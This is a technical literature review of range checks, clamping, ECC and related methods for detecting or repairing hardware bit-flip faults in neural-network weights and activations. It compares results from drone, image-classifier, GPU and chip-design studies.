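The detector tests cover only flips in weights, and in the maze these flips were present from before the agent's first step until the end. Because the network only reads its weights during inference, such a flip has the same effect as a bit stuck at the wrong value, so the results should also hold for permanent faults during inference. They don't show how quickly the check would respond to a flip that occurs mid-flight. The 2022 paper is unclear about when weights were flipped in the drone tests. Its description of the method places weight faults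 before inference, but its account of the drone task mentions injection at a single random step.

The error rates are very high. The lowest nonzero rate on the drone's scale is 10⁻⁵, ten billion times the 10⁻¹⁵ that conventional systems require. The results are relevant to memory that runs at low voltage, for which the 2022 paper cites bit error rates above 1%. A drone with ordinary memory and an occasional particle strike should be tested with a single flip. Both studies include low error rates, but neither reports a gain from the range check at one flip per network.

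### Later work on drones

No other research group appears to have repeated the maze or drone tests, and related work on drones has mostly taken other approaches. *MAVFI* replaces fixed ranges with either a Gaussian model of normal values or an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal data that reproduces abnormal data poorly.

*BERRY* (2023) trains the drone's network to tolerate the low-voltage errors that make a range check attractive. The training can take place in advance or on the drone itself. A network that tolerates more errors lets the computer run at a lower voltage, and the reported gains are a 15.62% saving in flight energy and 18.51% more missions. The 2021 and 2022 papers measure how well a drone flies despite faults, not how much energy it could save by accepting them. A designer could combine the two methods by training the network to tolerate small errors and using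 a range check for large ones.

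## Fault injection in image networks

The drone studies measured how well an agent performed with the range check, but not how many harmful faults the check caught or how many of its alarms were for harmful faults. Both are easier to measure in image classifiers, because a researcher can flip one bit, run the network on one image and see whether the label changes. Most experiments on image classifiers check activations instead of weights, but their results are still relevant to the weight check because a faulty weight produces faulty activations.

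### Activation ranges in four classifiers

*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) presents the detector that Wan and colleagues cite as similar to their own. Li and colleagues simulated faults in AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and in the much smaller ConvNet, which has 10.

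Without faults, the activations of each layer stay within a limited range. In AlexNet, this range is about −692 to 663 in the first layer and −5.5 to 15.8 in the last. When Li and colleagues injected faults into a 16-bit floating-point version of AlexNet, 80% of the wrong values that changed the label lay outside their layer's range, compared with 9.67% of those that didn't.

They widened these ranges by 10% and built a detector from them. During inference, the main processor checks each layer's results in a shared buffer while the chip computes the next layer. This saves time, but the next layer may already have used a wrong value by the time the detector flags it.

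In tests with 180,000 faults, one per run, across three networks and four number formats, the detector caught an average of 92.5% of the faults that changed the label (its recall). With the detector, the estimated failure rate of Eyeriss, a research chip for neural networks, fell from 8.55 to 0.35 failures per billion hours (FIT) with 32-bit floating point and from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT with 16-bit. The car safety standard ISO 26262 suggests a limit of 10 FIT for the whole chip that contains such an accelerator.

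The 92.5% figure comes from favourable cases. Li and colleagues left out ConvNet and two fixed-point formats because harmful faults there often leave activations within their normal range. They use one of these formats, Q(1,5,10), elsewhere to represent Eyeriss's 16-bit fixed-point numbers.

A weight check could do better than an activation check in the Q(1,5,10) format. The format's limit is 32, which is far below AlexNet's largest first-layer activations and only twice its largest last-layer ones, so an activation check has little headroom. But in a layer with weights from −0.6 to 0.6, a weight check can detect flips in six of the sixteen bits, according to the headroom rule.

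The weights also needed protection most. With the Q(1,5,10) number format, faults in the buffer that holds the weights changed the label in 2.87% to 4.13% of runs in the three large networks, while faults in the shared buffer did so in at most 0.16%. ConvNet was far more fragile, with rates above 66% for both buffers. The maze network of Wan and colleagues is probably smaller still, so it may be more vulnerable than results from large classifiers suggest.

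### An unusual definition of precision

Li and colleagues report an average precision of 90.21%. Precision usually means the share of alarms that are correct, but they define it as

1 − (harmless faults flagged) / (all faults injected).

The 2025 retrospective by Li and colleagues leaves out the "1 −" from the original formula. Under that version, its 90.2% would mean that nine in ten injected faults were harmless but set off an alarm. The original formula is clearly the intended one, and it implies that about 9.8% of the injected faults were harmless but set off an alarm.

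By this definition, a detector that never raises an alarm has a precision of 100%. The usual precision depends on the share s of faults that change the label:

0.925·s / (0.925·s + 0.098).

In AlexNet, s was 0.38% with 32-bit floating point and 7.19% with a 32-bit fixed-point format that has 21 integer bits. The formula then gives precisions of about 3% and 40%, respectively. These estimates are rough because they apply averages to individual formats, but they suggest that most of the alarms were benign.

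Benign alarms do little harm when faults are rare and the device repeats the calculation in response. At the error rates in the drone experiments, almost every run contains a fault, so a device that repeated the calculation after each alarm might never finish. Skipping avoids this problem, but then every benign alarm removes a weight.

### Clamping activations in eight networks

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* describes Ranger, which clamps activations to their recorded range instead of raising an alarm. Ranger adds a clamp after each activation function, such as ReLU, and after any pooling, reshaping or joining step that directly follows one.

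The extra clamps stop a fault from growing between activation functions. Suppose one ReLU has an upper bound of 10 and the next has a bound of 1,000. If a fault in the pooling step between them turns 2 into 1,026, a clamp at the second ReLU reduces it only to 1,000. A clamp straight after the pooling step reduces it to 10, because it can use the first ReLU's bound: pooling can't produce a value larger than its largest input.

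The test covered six classifiers and two networks that steer a car from camera images. In each run, one bit flipped in the 32-bit fixed-point result of a calculation. For steering, the researchers measured how often the error exceeded 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees, then averaged the four rates.

| Networks | Harmful faults without Ranger | Harmful faults with Ranger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers (average) | 14.92% | 0.44% | 34 times |
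| Comma.ai steering | 24.98% | 0.49% | 50 times |
| Nvidia Dave steering | 20.42% | 7.35% | 2.8 times |

In one run, a bit flip changed the steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91. Ranger helped the Dave network least because the network's last step is an arctangent, which can turn a small error into a large change in the angle.

The researchers retrained Dave without this step and then tried a tighter bound, which cut off the largest 0.1% of the recorded activations. The share of faults that caused errors above 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%. On clean images, the tighter bound raised the average steering error only from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, but it raised the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, by 41%. The paper calls this loss marginal, but the 41% rise suggests that steering became much worse on a small number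 of frames.

Ranger increased the number of arithmetic operations by 0.53% on average. The measured running time rose by about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds, close to the overhead that Wan and colleagues report for their weight check.

The researchers assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so these results don't show how well clamping handles weight faults. They also used only ten images per network and injected no faults into the last fully connected layer, where they had found clamping ineffective. That layer was the most fragile part of the drone network. They suggest duplicating its calculations, which adds little computation because the layer is small.

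In a further test with 16-bit numbers (14 bits before the binary point and 2 after), Ranger reduced the average rate of harmful faults from 15.11% to 0.93%. Range checks work best when a format can hold values far above the normal range, as this one does with its limit of about 8,000.

### How wide the margin has to be

Li and colleagues tested their detector only on runs that contained a fault, so the results don't show whether their 10% margin is enough to prevent false alarms on new images.

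Other studies had few or no false alarms without a margin. In the Ranger experiments, clean activations in VGG16 exceeded the recorded range in 5 of 50,000 cases, and clamping them didn't reduce the network's accuracy. Geissler and colleagues recorded their ranges on 143,000 training images and had no false alarms.

In *ProGIP*, Joshi, So and colleagues needed a much wider margin. They studied a method for recognising images unlike those in the training set. It runs the network forwards, then backwards to find how each pixel affects the result, and then forwards again on a slightly altered image. They added a version of Ranger that raises alarms without clamping, and widened its margin in steps of 50% until no fault-free run caused an alarm. They stopped at 300%, making each bound four times the recorded value. An ordinary classifier may need a narrower margin, because this test included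 unfamiliar images and the backward pass.

Even with the 300% margin, which quadruples each bound, the detector missed 293 of the 17,890 failures that faults caused, or 1.6%. The tests ran on graphics processors, and most harmful flips hit high-order bits. In 32-bit floating point, such flips can make a value so large that quadrupling the bound makes almost no difference to detection. In fixed point, quadrupling the bound would let flips in two more bits go undetected.

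This version of Ranger added 135% to the running time on average. Joshi and colleagues attribute the overhead mainly to the extra code that their software called at every ReLU layer during the backward pass, and note that optimised code would be faster. Their own detector checks only two values, the largest gradient from the backward pass and the final confidence score. It missed 412 failures and added 0.84% to the running time.

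Fixed weights don't need a margin for new images, so Wan and colleagues most likely copied the 10% margin along with the rest of the activation detector. Li and colleagues don't report testing any other value.

### Detecting weight faults through activations

Geissler and colleagues injected faults into weights and activations, but their detector checked only activations. They tested three classifiers that used 32-bit floating-point numbers and flipped one random bit per image. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that came with a wrong label. The table leaves out runs with infinite or undefined values, which they counted separately.

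| Network | Location of fault | Faults that changed the label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | weights | 1.8% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| VGG-16 | weights | 2.4% | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| AlexNet | weights | 2.2% | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-50 | activations | 1.3% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| VGG-16 | activations | 1.6% | 0.820 | 1.000 |
| AlexNet | activations | 1.3% | 0.913 | 0.994 |

A weight fault is easy to detect in the activations because a convolutional layer reuses each weight across the image. Suppose a flip turns a weight of 0.05 into 1.7 × 10³⁷. Wherever the filter multiplies a positive input by this weight, the sum becomes enormous, so most of the filter's output map may exceed the bound.

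If the original weight was −0.05, the same flip makes the sums very negative. ReLU replaces them with zero, which is within the normal range, so the detector raises no alarm. The network loses one feature of the image, but this rarely changes the label. In runs without an alarm, weight faults changed the label at most about 0.02% of the time.

Flips of the top exponent bit caused at least 99.5% of the wrong labels that came from weight faults. A random flip hits this bit one time in 32, or 3.1%, yet the activation detector raised an alarm in only 1.9% of runs for ResNet-50, 2.7% for VGG-16 and 2.4% for AlexNet. The remaining top-bit flips evidently left the activations in range, and ReLU probably accounts for many of them. A weight check would flag top-bit flips whether or not the activations stayed in range.

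These figures give a rough estimate of how well a weight check would work on the same networks. If it flagged every top-bit flip and nothing else, its recall would be at least 99.5%. Its precision would be about 59% for ResNet-50, 86% for VGG-16 and 80% for AlexNet, counting infinite and undefined results as harmful. The real precision would be lower, because the check would also flag some harmless flips in lower exponent bits. In floating point, a weight check should therefore catch about as many harmful faults, but flag more harmless ones.

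The comparison between weight checks and activation checks changes in fixed-point formats. In Q(1,4,11), a flip can turn a weight of 0.05 into 8.05, which adds 8 to the sum when the input is 1. The upper bounds for AlexNet's activations in this study lie between 65 and 170, so an activation check would probably miss the fault, but a weight check with a bound of 0.66 would catch it. Geissler and colleagues limit their conclusions to formats with eight exponent bits, such as 32-bit floating point and bfloat16.

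Precision was lower for activation faults because clean activations vary much more than weights. A flip in a lower exponent bit can push a large activation just past its bound without changing the label. In AlexNet, top-bit flips caused only 24.5% of the wrong labels from activation faults.

Each check also misses some faults regardless of the format. A weight check can't detect faults in activations or in the arithmetic circuits. An activation check can't detect a faulty weight while its inputs are zero, so the fault may go unnoticed until an image produces a nonzero input. A scan of the weights at start-up would find the fault before the first image and identify which weight to skip or restore.

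### Comparing repairs

Geissler and colleagues compared five ways to repair activations after an alarm: clamping, zeroing, Backflip, averaging and rescaling. The last two use the rest of the layer's output. Averaging replaces each out-of-range value with the mean of the values at the same position in the layer's healthy output maps. Rescaling shrinks the large values in a map to fit the normal range while keeping their order.

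This test flipped only sign and exponent bits, which made harmful faults about four times as common. The table shows how often ten such faults changed a correct label.

| Repair | Weight faults: ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | AlexNet | Activation faults: ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 65.0% | 62.4% | 37.2% | 40.4% | 31.9% |
| Clamping | 2.3% | 53.5% | 54.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
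| Zeroing | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Backflip | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Averaging | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 16.4% |
| Rescaling | 0.2% | 9.0% | 21.1% | 16.1% | 8.2% | 24.2% |

Clamping worked well for activation faults but barely helped VGG-16 and AlexNet with weight faults, probably because a weight fault can produce many more wrong values. An activation fault leaves one value at the upper bound, which later layers can usually tolerate. A weight fault can leave a whole output map at the upper bound, as if the filter had found its feature everywhere in the image. Zeroing those values makes the feature seem absent instead, which does much less harm.

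Clamping may have worked better in ResNet-50 than in VGG-16 because ResNet-50's upper bounds are lower. They lie between 1 and 45, while those of VGG-16 reach 360. Backflip matches zeroing in the table because it also sets extremely large values to zero, and nearly all harmful weight faults produce such values.

The results support zero as a replacement, as did the calculations for skipped weights. However, zeroing an activation discards the whole sum, including the correct products, at every position where the sum is out of range, while skipping a weight removes only the faulty product. A weight check with skipping should therefore do at least as well on these weight faults, though the study didn't test one.

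None of the repairs can restore an infinite or undefined value. With ten weight faults, such values appeared in 22% of VGG-16 runs and 26% of AlexNet runs, and the range checks didn't reduce these rates. A weight check could prevent many of these cases by skipping the huge weight before it causes an overflow.

Geissler and colleagues also tested how dangerous the wrong labels were. They retrained ResNet-50 on traffic-camera images and called a mistake critical if it put a road user into a less vulnerable group, for example by labelling a pedestrian as a car or as background. A single weight fault changed the label in 6.8% of runs and caused a critical mistake in 2.8% of all runs. An activation fault changed the label in 2.8% of runs but caused a critical mistake in 2.2% of all runs, because the wrong label was most often "background". Clamping reduced critical mistakes from weight faults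 to 0.3% of runs, and zeroing to 0.0%.

### Checking weights by their statistics

In *EPSILON*, Khalil and Hoque (2025) check weights directly, but with each layer's statistics instead of its minimum and maximum. Their networks run on approximate multipliers, circuits that save energy by giving slightly wrong products. They also have several exits, which are extra outputs at intermediate layers. If an exit's confidence is high enough, the network returns that exit's label and skips the remaining layers.

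Before deployment, EPSILON records the mean, standard deviation, quartiles and sparsity pattern (the distribution of zero and nonzero weights) of each layer. During inference, it works as follows:

1. If any exit is confident enough, EPSILON accepts its label and checks nothing.
2. Otherwise, it compares the sparsity pattern of each layer with the recorded one and flags the layer if the difference exceeds a threshold T.
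3. In a flagged layer, it replaces every weight that lies further than T from the mean with the nearest valid value, taken from the quartiles.
4. It runs the network again with the corrected weights.

The threshold is

T = (3 + α)·σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the layer. Early layers and layers with many connections have a higher α.

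This threshold can be tighter than a minimum and maximum. If the weights of the example layer have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, T is between 0.3 and 0.4. Step 3 would then correct a flip from 0.05 to 0.55, which a range check with bounds of ±0.66 misses. A single unusually large weight also raises T much less than it widens a range.

The disadvantage is that clean weights can also lie outside the threshold. If the clean weights follow a bell curve, about 2,700 in every million are more than three standard deviations from the mean, and about 63 are more than four. Whenever EPSILON flagged a layer, it would also replace these weights, which are the largest clean weights in the layer.

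Several details of the design could let serious faults through. Step 2 could miss a flip from 0.05 to 8.05 because the flip doesn't change whether the weight is zero. Step 1 relies on a faulty network becoming less confident, but a large fault can make it more confident. Joshi and colleagues observed faults that raised a confidence score to nearly 1, compared with an average of about 0.10 for clean images. The formula for T also gives important layers a wider threshold, which makes the check less sensitive where Khalil and Hoque want it to be most accurate.

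EPSILON was tested against permanent faults in 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights of one layer. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, for one multiplier when half of the layer's weights have bits stuck at 1.

| Network | Faulty layer | Single-exit network without protection | EPSILON |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | final classifier | 18.84% | 89.72% |
| VGG16 | first convolutional layer | 10.18% | 25.78% |
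| WideResNet | final classifier | 34.24% | 86.25% |
| WideResNet | first convolutional layer | 32.72% | 11.12% |

EPSILON helped greatly when faults were in the final classifier but much less when they were in the first layer, where it lowered WideResNet's accuracy. With faults in 10% of the first layer's weights, WideResNet's accuracy was 73.32% without protection and 63.24% with EPSILON.

The headline accuracy of 80.05% is an average for VGG16 over four fault locations and all three fault rates. The paper's list of contributions attributes it to the 50% rate, but the average at that rate is 72.8%. The fairest comparison is with another multi-exit network, because extra exits provide some fault tolerance by themselves. The paper reports an average of 76.19% for that network, but the individual results average 72.9%, so EPSILON's lead is larger than the table shows.

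The theoretical guarantee is weaker than Khalil and Hoque report. They bound the probability of an error by

(1 − γ)ᴺ + exp(−α²/2p),

where γ is the confidence threshold, N the number of exits and p the fault rate. For γ = 0.7, N = 4, α = 0.7 and p = 0.5, they give a result of 0.1855, which would guarantee an accuracy above 81%. The formula actually gives about 0.62, so it guarantees only about 38%.

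EPSILON reports no precision or recall for its detector, and the time and energy the check uses are hard to separate from what early exits save. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, EPSILON took 220 milliseconds per image, compared with about 246 for the single-exit network and 228 for the other multi-exit one. It also used about 28% less energy on average than the single-exit network. Its stored statistics take less than a kilobyte per layer, which is still far more than the two bounds needed for a range check.

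The repair would also be harder on a real chip than in simulation, because rewriting a weight doesn't fix a stuck bit. The device would need to store the corrected weights in fault-free memory or skip the affected weights during the calculation.

### Newer formats and networks

Many current devices store weights and activations as 8-bit integers. The retrospective by Li and colleagues lists later estimates for six 8-bit image classifiers, in which a fault in one unit's output changed the result in 0.15% (VGG19) to 0.8% (AlexNet) of cases. These low rates are consistent with a tightly scaled format, which allows only small errors.

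*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* predicts that clamping would still work in 8-bit networks but does not test this. Ma and Bloom's later experiments, in which clamping barely helped, make the prediction doubtful for tightly scaled formats.

All the networks in these experiments are convolutional. Activation checks face a different problem in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with the methods of language models. A vision transformer normalises the values for each patch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If a fault makes one of 768 values enormous, normalisation reduces it to about 28 and pushes all the others close to zero. This destroys nearly all the information about the patch, but every value may still be within its recorded range.

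Li and colleagues recommend placing detectors after normalisation layers, because the older type of normalisation in AlexNet often makes a fault harmless. In a transformer, an activation check would need to come before normalisation to detect a huge value. A weight check avoids the problem because it reads the weights before the network uses them.

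## Evidence from circuits and chips

In a simulation, the researcher chooses how often and where bits flip. Data centre records and particle-beam tests show how well these choices, including bit error rates as high as 0.01, match real hardware.

### Error rates in practice

Some of the best records of silent errors come from companies that train large language models, because one faulty graphics processor (GPU) can spoil the work of thousands of others. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent data corruption in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about 510 failures per billion hours (FIT) per GPU. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one roughly every eight days.

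*LLM-PRISM* (2026) gives two similar figures. Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google estimated one silent corruption event every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta counted only errors that interrupted the job, and it may have missed others, since most of the incidents at ByteDance set off no alarm in the training software.

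These rates are tiny per bit. If every incident at ByteDance had been a flipped bit in a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, the expected BER after a year without repairs would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, more than a trillion times lower than 0.01. The raw flip rate must be higher, because the count leaves out flips that error-correcting codes repaired.

Meta (2025) reports that silent corruption now affects about one device in a thousand, compared with a historical rate of one soft-error fault per million devices. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, points out that the newer figure counts chips with a defect that can cause silent errors, and that nobody knows how many errors those chips make per hour. The figure therefore can't be converted to a bit error rate (BER).

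The highest rates in the literature are for low-voltage memory and for space. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a flip rate of 3.5% for drones that run at low voltage, but gives neither the chip nor the voltage. Its source is *Mulberry* (2024), another paper led by Wan, so the figure adds little independent support for the rates in the drone simulations. *SAVE* also cites 16 million flips a day for one satellite. If the satellite carried 32 gigabytes of memory, that would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵ flips per bit per day, sixty times the rate that Ma and Bloom use for low Earth orbit.

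Engineers partly choose the error rate of a low-voltage device, because they can keep lowering the voltage to save energy until the network no longer tolerates the errors. A bit error rate (BER) of 0.01 could therefore be realistic for such a device.

### What real faults look like

Lei and colleagues attributed all the corruption they detected to permanent faults, yet the faulty GPUs made mistakes only occasionally. They repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU and estimated an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

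A range check on the results would be certain to catch only the infinity. Zero would usually pass because almost every allowed range includes it, and the number with the wrong sign would pass if the bounds were roughly symmetric and wide enough. A range check on the weights would catch none of the three errors, because the weights were correct.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a similar variety of errors from more than three million hours of simulations that injected faults into the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU. Some faults produced infinity or NaN, some set a result to zero, and others flipped bits, usually more than one at a time.

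For *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues placed two types of GPU in neutron beams nearly a billion times as intense as the natural flux at sea level. A single neutron often corrupted a row or a rectangular block of a matrix, because many calculations share the circuits that schedule them. The paper reports relative error rates to protect business information, so it doesn't give a bit error rate.

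To reproduce these errors in software, the researchers injected several kinds of fault into YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images. With 16-bit numbers, this mixture caused 3.5 times as many critical errors (wrong or missing objects) as single-bit flips did, and with 32-bit numbers, 8.7 times as many. The share of critical errors was also close to that in the beam. Experiments that flip only one bit per run may therefore understate the harm from faults in calculations.

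One of these tests indirectly supports skipping. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 parallel threads. Faults that set one result to zero in every thread of a group changed the 32-bit network's output in 4.0% of runs, while faults that set those results to random values caused critical errors in 50.1% of runs. With 16-bit numbers, the figures were 13.7% for zeros and 45.7% for random values.

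Real faults can also last longer than the calculation they first affect. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), an image classifier running on a reprogrammable chip in a proton beam labelled 61 images correctly, then labelled the next 39 "bird", although the test set contained no birds. Nothing appeared in the system log. The failure lasted until a scheduled reload rewrote the chip's configuration, its memories and the model. A weight check would have helped only if the fault was in the weights, and the fault's location couldn't be determined from the test.

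### When error-correcting codes are enough

If bit flips are independent and hit only stored data, ordinary ECC can handle fairly high error rates. The next table is for a million 16-bit weights stored in 64-bit words, each with eight check bits. Only words with two or more wrong bits remain damaged after correction.

| BER | Wrong weight bits before correction | Words ECC can't repair (of 250,000) |
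|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 16 | 0.0006 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 160 | 0.06 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,600 | 6 |
| 10⁻³ | 16,000 | 610 |
| 10⁻² | 160,000 | 41,000 |

Up to a BER of 10⁻⁵, ECC leaves almost no errors for a range check to catch. At 10⁻³, the two could work together. ECC can detect two wrong bits in a word but can't locate them among its four weights, and a range check may then identify the weight to skip. At 10⁻², ECC fails in 16% of words. It also fails at lower BERs if flips come in bursts, as they often do in DRAM.

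Zheng and colleagues write that ECC is typically limited to high-end hardware and that many off-the-shelf GPUs lack it. They report that it takes 10% to 20% more memory and lowers performance by 2% to 3%. Range checks are best suited to unprotected devices whose weight format can represent values far outside the range of the actual weights.

With ECC in place, memory may no longer be the least reliable part. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) counted one memory error per 26,093 node-hours on the Delta supercomputer's A100 GPUs, compared with one per 800 node-hours in the other hardware and the links between GPUs. But the comparison would look very different if it included memory errors that the GPU failed to contain, which made up 61% of all errors that users' jobs hadn't caused.

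ECC also misses faults in arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 GPU multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32-bit registers. According to *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), a particle strike on this logic can flip a bit of the sum, and the GPU then writes the wrong sum to memory, where ECC treats it as correct data.

In neutron tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, ECC reduced silent errors by only 14% to 22% in three networks. These figures don't measure how well ECC protects stored weights, because they tested errors in the GPU core and kept the beam away from main memory. ECC covered only registers, caches and other memory on the chip.

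They also conclude that ECC failed to reduce critical errors, but their figures for YOLOv1, an earlier object detector, imply that critical errors became about six times as common with ECC. Critical errors made up 8% of silent errors without ECC and 61% with it, while ECC reduced total silent errors by 21%. It's hard to see how ECC could cause this increase, and small numbers of critical errors are a more likely explanation.

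### A range check on sums

Wan also worked on *CREATE*, the chip design that checks sums and relies on ECC to protect the weights. It targets timing errors. At low voltage, signals take longer to pass through a circuit, so a sum may not be ready when the chip reads it. The high bits fail most often because carries from the lower bits reach them last.

The chip multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products in 24-bit accumulators. It then divides each sum by a fixed scale to convert it back to 8 bits. Valid results lie between −127 and 127 after this division, so the checking unit zeroes any sum whose magnitude exceeds 127 times the scale.

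Wide accumulators provide the headroom that fully scaled 8-bit weights lack. The product of two 8-bit numbers can reach 16,384, and the sum of a column of 128 products could reach about 2.1 million, so the designer has to leave room for sums that large. In practice, positive and negative products mostly cancel. If the scale is 100, for example, valid sums lie between −12,700 and 12,700, while the accumulator can hold values up to about 8.4 million, 660 times the bound. By the headroom rule, the check then detects a flip in any of the top ten bits. On an H100, which has 32-bit registers, the same bound would make 18 bits detectable.

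The other 14 bits of the accumulator are harder to protect. A flip that changes the sum by 8,192 often leaves it within bounds but shifts the final 8-bit result by about 82 steps. But timing errors are most common in the high bits, where the check works best.

The check is a poor substitute for ECC on the weights. If a flip turns an 8-bit weight from 11 into −117 and the input is 20, the sum changes by only 2,560, which would leave most sums in range.

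Setting out-of-range sums to zero also makes the choice of scale more important. If an unusual input produces a correct sum just beyond the bound, this design returns 0, whereas a chip that clamps would return 127. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* reports that a suitable bound during training reduced the harm from silent corruption but couldn't prevent NaN, and that it could make training on healthy hardware worse.

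The checking units add 0.08% to the chip's area and 0.10% to its power. These increases are small because the array has 16,384 multipliers but only 128 columns to check. Checking weights as they enter the array could take a similar number of units. Putting a comparator beside every multiplier would also catch flips that happen after the weights enter, but it would take 128 times as many units.

### How much energy the check saves

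CREATE's main tests use JARVIS-1, a software agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. A language model (the planner) divides a task into smaller ones, and a much smaller network (the controller) chooses each action. Without protection, the planner began to fail at a bit error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the controller at about 10⁻⁴. The controller can correct a bad action at the next step, but the agent may follow a bad plan for many steps.

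At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵ in the planner, the check raised the success rate from 0% to 85% for making a wooden pickaxe and from 0% to 83% for a stone one. At an error rate of 0.005 in the controller, it raised success by up to 73 and 48 percentage points respectively. When the whole system ran at 0.75 volts instead of the normal 0.9, unprotected agents almost always failed. Agents with the check recovered on average 71% of their fault-free success rate.

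The remaining failures came largely from the planner, whose activations include a few very large values. These widen the valid range and let bigger errors through. CREATE shrinks these values by multiplying the weights in advance by a Hadamard matrix, a rotation that spreads each large value across many positions. With four positions, for example, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). Later weights reverse the rotation, so the network's output stays the same. The smaller values allow a tighter bound. Together, the check and the rotation recovered 97% of the fault-free success rate.

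Energy savings are measured at the lowest voltage at which agents still perform normally, relative to the standard 0.9 volts. The range check alone saved an average of 11.1% of computation energy. Rotation added 18.8 percentage points, and a controller that lowers its voltage during less critical steps added 10.7. The whole system therefore saved 40.6%, of which the range check accounts for little more than a quarter.

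Energy use rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so an 11.1% saving corresponds to running at about 0.85 volts. Computation accounts for 62% to 79% of the chip's energy use, depending on the network, so the check would save about 7% to 9% of the total. These results come from simulations of the finished chip layout, not a manufactured chip.

CREATE also compares its range check with ThUnderVolt, an older design that uses extra circuits to bypass any multiplier whose result is late. At low voltage, ThUnderVolt removed so much of the calculation that agents succeeded less often and took more steps, which increased their energy use. The range check removes only sums that are far too large and leaves the smaller errors, which the network can tolerate.

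### Masking bits known to be wrong

Minerva (2016), a chip design by Reagen, Whatmough and colleagues, was an early attempt to run the weight memory of a neural network at low voltage. Its circuits read each bit twice, a moment apart. If the two readings differ, the chip treats the bit as unreliable and replaces it with the weight's sign bit, a technique called bit masking.

Bit masking works well because, in two's complement, the leading bits of a small weight all equal the sign bit. The table compares it with a range check and skipping for a Q(1,4,11) layer with bounds of ±0.66.

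| True weight | Faulty bit | Value with the fault | After bit masking | After range check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 8.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1/4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Masking restores the weight exactly unless the correct bit differs from the sign bit, as in the last row. For the weight 0.05, the expected squared error is nearly 300 times smaller after masking than after a range check. This assumes that the chip can recover a failed sign bit, for instance by copying the next bit, which always matches it in this layer.

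A range check flags a weight as faulty based only on its size, and it can't identify which bit to repair. But it works whatever caused the fault, whereas Minerva can't detect a stored bit flipped by a particle, because both of its readings return the same wrong value. Masking also needs special circuits in the memory, while a processor can run a range check in software.

### Protecting GPU memory in software

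SAVE, a system by Zheng and colleagues, protects networks on GPUs without changing the hardware or retraining the model. It assumes that the processor's main memory is safe and that the GPU has a small region where bits never flip. On Nvidia's Orin, a chip for vehicles and robots, this region holds only 5 to 6 megabytes. Running the whole network there would make it more than 1,000 times slower, so SAVE uses the region selectively.

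It chooses by sorting the bits of each value into three groups:

- Robust bits barely affect the result, for instance because a flip changes the value by less than 10⁻⁵.
- Ranging bits are the same in every valid value, so a range check can test them.
- Vulnerable bits are all the others, and SAVE has to check them by repeating part of the calculation.

Every 32-bit floating-point number between 0.15 and 0.26 begins with the same eight bits, so one range comparison checks all eight. SAVE assigns safe memory first to the values with the most vulnerable bits.

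SAVE calculates its ranges instead of recording them. From the possible inputs, such as pixel values from 0 to 1, it works out the smallest and largest result each layer could produce. Valid inputs can't cause false alarms, except through rounding, but the range can be very wide. If a unit adds 1,000 inputs, half with a weight of 0.05 and half with −0.05, its sum could be anywhere from −25 to 25. With random inputs, the sum is typically only about 0.5 above or below zero. A recorded range would be much tighter and catch more faults, but it could flag an unusual but correct result. SAVE narrows some ranges by splitting them into smaller intervals.

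SAVE leaves the weights in ordinary GPU memory. After each layer, it copies the layer's weights back to the main processor and, instead of applying a range check, compares them with a clean copy while the GPU works on the next layer. This detects flips that a range check would miss, including flips in 8-bit weights that use the full 8-bit range. If SAVE finds an error, it restarts the calculation from the affected layer.

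Zheng and colleagues tested the bit sorting on all 374 million weight bits of the image classifier ResNet-18. SAVE labelled 76.5% of them robust, and none of these reduced accuracy when flipped alone. About 12.5% of all the bits did reduce accuracy, an average of four per 32-bit weight. A range check detected flips in only two bits per weight in the earlier floating-point examples, so it would probably miss some of these.

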